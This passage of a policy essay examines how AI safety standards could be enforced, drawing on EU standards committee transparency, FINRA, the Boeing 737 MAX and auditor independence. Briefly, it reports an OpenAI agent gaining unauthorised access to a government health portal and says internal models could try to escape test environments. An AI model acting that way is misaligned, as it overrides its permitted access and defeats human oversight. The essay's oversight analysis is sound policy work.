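Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. But the committee has more than 300 experts, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), so the Observatory found fewer than half of them. If the committee has exactly 300 members, nobody has counted the other 157, and the true share could be anywhere between:

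78 / 300 = 26%

(78 + 157) / 300 = 78%

The Commission gave a different figure in February 2026, when it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half in a questionnaire from the committee's inclusiveness group. Yet in January 2025 it had told the Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The two counts may classify consultants differently, since a self-employed consultant working for a technology company could describe themselves as independent. The Commission cannot settle the matter because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

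The number of experts a company has in a working group matters because the group looks for consensus. A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each and send an expert through each one. One anonymous expert told the Observatory that they had heard people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for a European consumer group, had also seen experts from different countries defend comments by colleagues at the same company.

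A company can influence a standard's text before any discussion starts. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

Other groups do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The EU gives these two organisations, together with one consumer and one environmental organisation, about €4.2 million a year, which pays for some experts but has to cover all their standards work, most of it outside AI.

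### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to name the experts' employers, make consultants disclose their clients and release meeting minutes. The Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect until the Official Journal cites them, so the public's right to read EU law does not cover them. It added that releasing working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

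The committee's code of conduct is less strict than the Observatory implied. It allows participants to reveal who other participants are and whom they work for, as long as the information is in the official minutes or they have consent. Even so, one member of a non-profit organisation thought the confidentiality rules were so broad that they prohibited any discussion of who was on the committee.

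In April 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission that important questions about transparency remained open. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on public access to finished standards but not on access to minutes or lists of participants.

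The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and with a meaningful review of the finished standards. Two days after closing the case, Anjinho announced that she had asked the Commission to make the bodies' work more transparent, through suggestions it does not have to follow.

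A public list of the experts, their employers and any clients they represent would show whether seven experts who agree work for seven organisations or one, and would reveal little about the technical discussions. The planned Standards Authority should publish such a list too, since its critics already suspect its founders' motives.

### What FINRA can do that a voluntary body cannot

FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Its members' fees pay for this, but its power comes from a law that requires almost every American brokerage firm that deals with the public to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals. The three AI companies have borrowed the idea of a private body, but no law requires developers to join theirs and no government agency oversees it.

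With that support, FINRA has punished large members. In 2021 it ordered the share-trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, the largest penalty it had ever imposed. Robinhood could not avoid the penalty by resigning from FINRA, because it would then have had to stop serving its customers.

FINRA has also missed serious fraud. The financier Allen Stanford ran a $7 billion fraud that collapsed in 2009. A committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005.

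Financial advisers who commit minor offences often stay in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. The study was possible because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records. A standards body for AI could likewise publish every incident and broken commitment, so that outsiders could judge its members and the body itself.

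The courts may limit how much power a private body can have. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Congress might therefore have to let a public agency review any decision by a private AI body to keep a developer out of the market.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can have full legal authority and still depend on the company it regulates. The FAA cannot employ enough specialists to check every part of an aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

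Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. After an 18-month investigation, the US House transport committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and had considered the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

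These employees worked for the FAA and Boeing at once, and Boeing controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An AI developer's safety testers could easily be in the same position in the week before a launch.

The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed three months later. So a regulator also has to be willing to use the evidence and authority it has.

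The FAA had relied on company employees for decades while flying became much safer, so the 737 MAX does not prove that delegation always fails. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. An AI law could give the same protection to a developer's testers and let them report directly to a regulator.

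### Who pays the auditor

Outside auditors may feel similar pressure if the company they check chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues left some factories under this system and randomly moved others to a new one. There, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements.

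These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution in response to the better auditing.

The experiment is a strong argument against letting AI developers choose their own assessors. The Standards Authority, which already plans to certify auditors, could also assign them, pay them from a common fund and send a second team to repeat some of their tests. However, the safety of a frontier model is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, and even honest auditors may lack the skill to find a hidden danger.

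### What gives a standard force

If a developer leaves a private body or ignores an auditor, only a law or a contract can make it comply. The laws and proposals of late 2026 differ mainly in who decides what safety requires and whether anyone can stop a release.

| | Who decides what safety requires | Main duty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly the developer | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
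| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | The law sets duties, and developers choose many of the limits | Assess and reduce severe risks | Yes |
| Australia's plan | Government standards, not yet written | Six duties, including independent evaluation | Not settled |
| US MONITOR Act, proposed | A new federal regulator | Get approval before release | Yes |
| Planned Standards Authority | The industry body | Not settled | Not announced |

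California's SB 53 holds developers to frameworks they write themselves and requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it takes account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A standard could therefore become enforceable if a developer promises to follow it, because the state's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer breaks that promise.

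The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. The law lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose more, so that legislators can write better rules later. It has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The approach only works if someone checks the disclosures, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to do so.

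The EU has much more power than California over a developer that refuses to cooperate. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand access to run its own evaluation, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million for each violation.

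Australia announced its plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June. Mills (2026) lists six duties in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them secure, manage serious risks, submit them to independent evaluation, report significant incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks, and update their practices as standards change. The last duty would help with outdated standards, because developers would have to keep up with new editions. A new regulator would enforce all six, but the government does not expect to introduce the bill until early 2027 and has not set the penalties.

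*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to judge danger without them. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

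Liability of this kind could give developers some reason to follow even a voluntary standard, but it works poorly for a disaster so large that the developer could never pay for the damage.

### Acceptable risk and models that never leave the company

Britain has one of the strongest testing institutes but no law to back it up. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety.

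First, nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The MPs want the government to decide this with advice from researchers, and to answer to Parliament for the decision. Neither technical committees nor developers would then make the value judgement.

The committee also wants independent verification of companies' safety claims. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI's assessment differs from the developer's. If AISI found that a model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and the developer's own tests suggested otherwise, AISI could try to persuade the company to wait but could not force it to. The MPs list the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap.

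Product standards normally apply when a company puts something on the market, so they may also miss models that a company trains and uses internally but has not released. Such a model could write much of the company's code, run experiments or try to escape from a test environment. A pause in public releases, such as the one Anthropic announced in November, does not remove these dangers if the company keeps using the model itself.

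Outsiders can test a product once it is on sale, but they can examine an internal model only with the company's permission or a legal right to do so. SB 53 makes a modest start by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not provide for anyone to go in and check them. The SAFE AI Act proposes putting evaluators inside the company, who could compare the summaries with what the model does.

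British law would also have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure an international convention on AI safety. Its report only makes recommendations, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give AISI or anyone else new powers.

### What would settle the question

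The clearest evidence that an industry body can enforce its standards would be a case where it blocked a founding member's release and the member obeyed, even though it lost money and a rival outside the body went ahead. A body that never blocked a release would be harder to judge, because members might fix their models before submitting them.

Suppose the Standards Authority reviewed 30 models in two years and approved them all. If one model in ten deserved to fail, the chance of receiving 30 acceptable ones in a row would be:

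0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

If the reviewers never blocked a release, either the members had held back their unsafe models or the reviewers had missed some. To find out which, an outside group could occasionally submit a realistic file for an invented model with a serious flaw. Reviewers who caught nine out of ten of these flaws would deserve some trust, even without having blocked a real release. The body should also publish how often it delayed a release, demanded a change or gave a member an exemption.

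Outside assessors need enough access to reach a different conclusion from the developer. METR managed this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on automated research, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could share. An assessor with only a few days and the public version of a model might agree with the developer only because it had no chance to find anything wrong.

A government institute could measure how access affects safety assessments by having two equally skilled teams test the same models. One team would have the access that developers usually offer. The other would have several weeks, versions without safeguards, the company's internal test records and permission to interview staff. If the two teams usually reached the same conclusions, ordinary access would be good enough. If the second team found serious problems in five models out of 20 and the first found them in only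 one, assessments based on ordinary access would deserve little weight.

The institute would also need the right to publish both teams' conclusions and the developer's response. The Standards Authority could include this right and the planted files in its rules before it reviews its first model. Its founders would accept these rules more readily now than after a failed review had delayed one of their launches.
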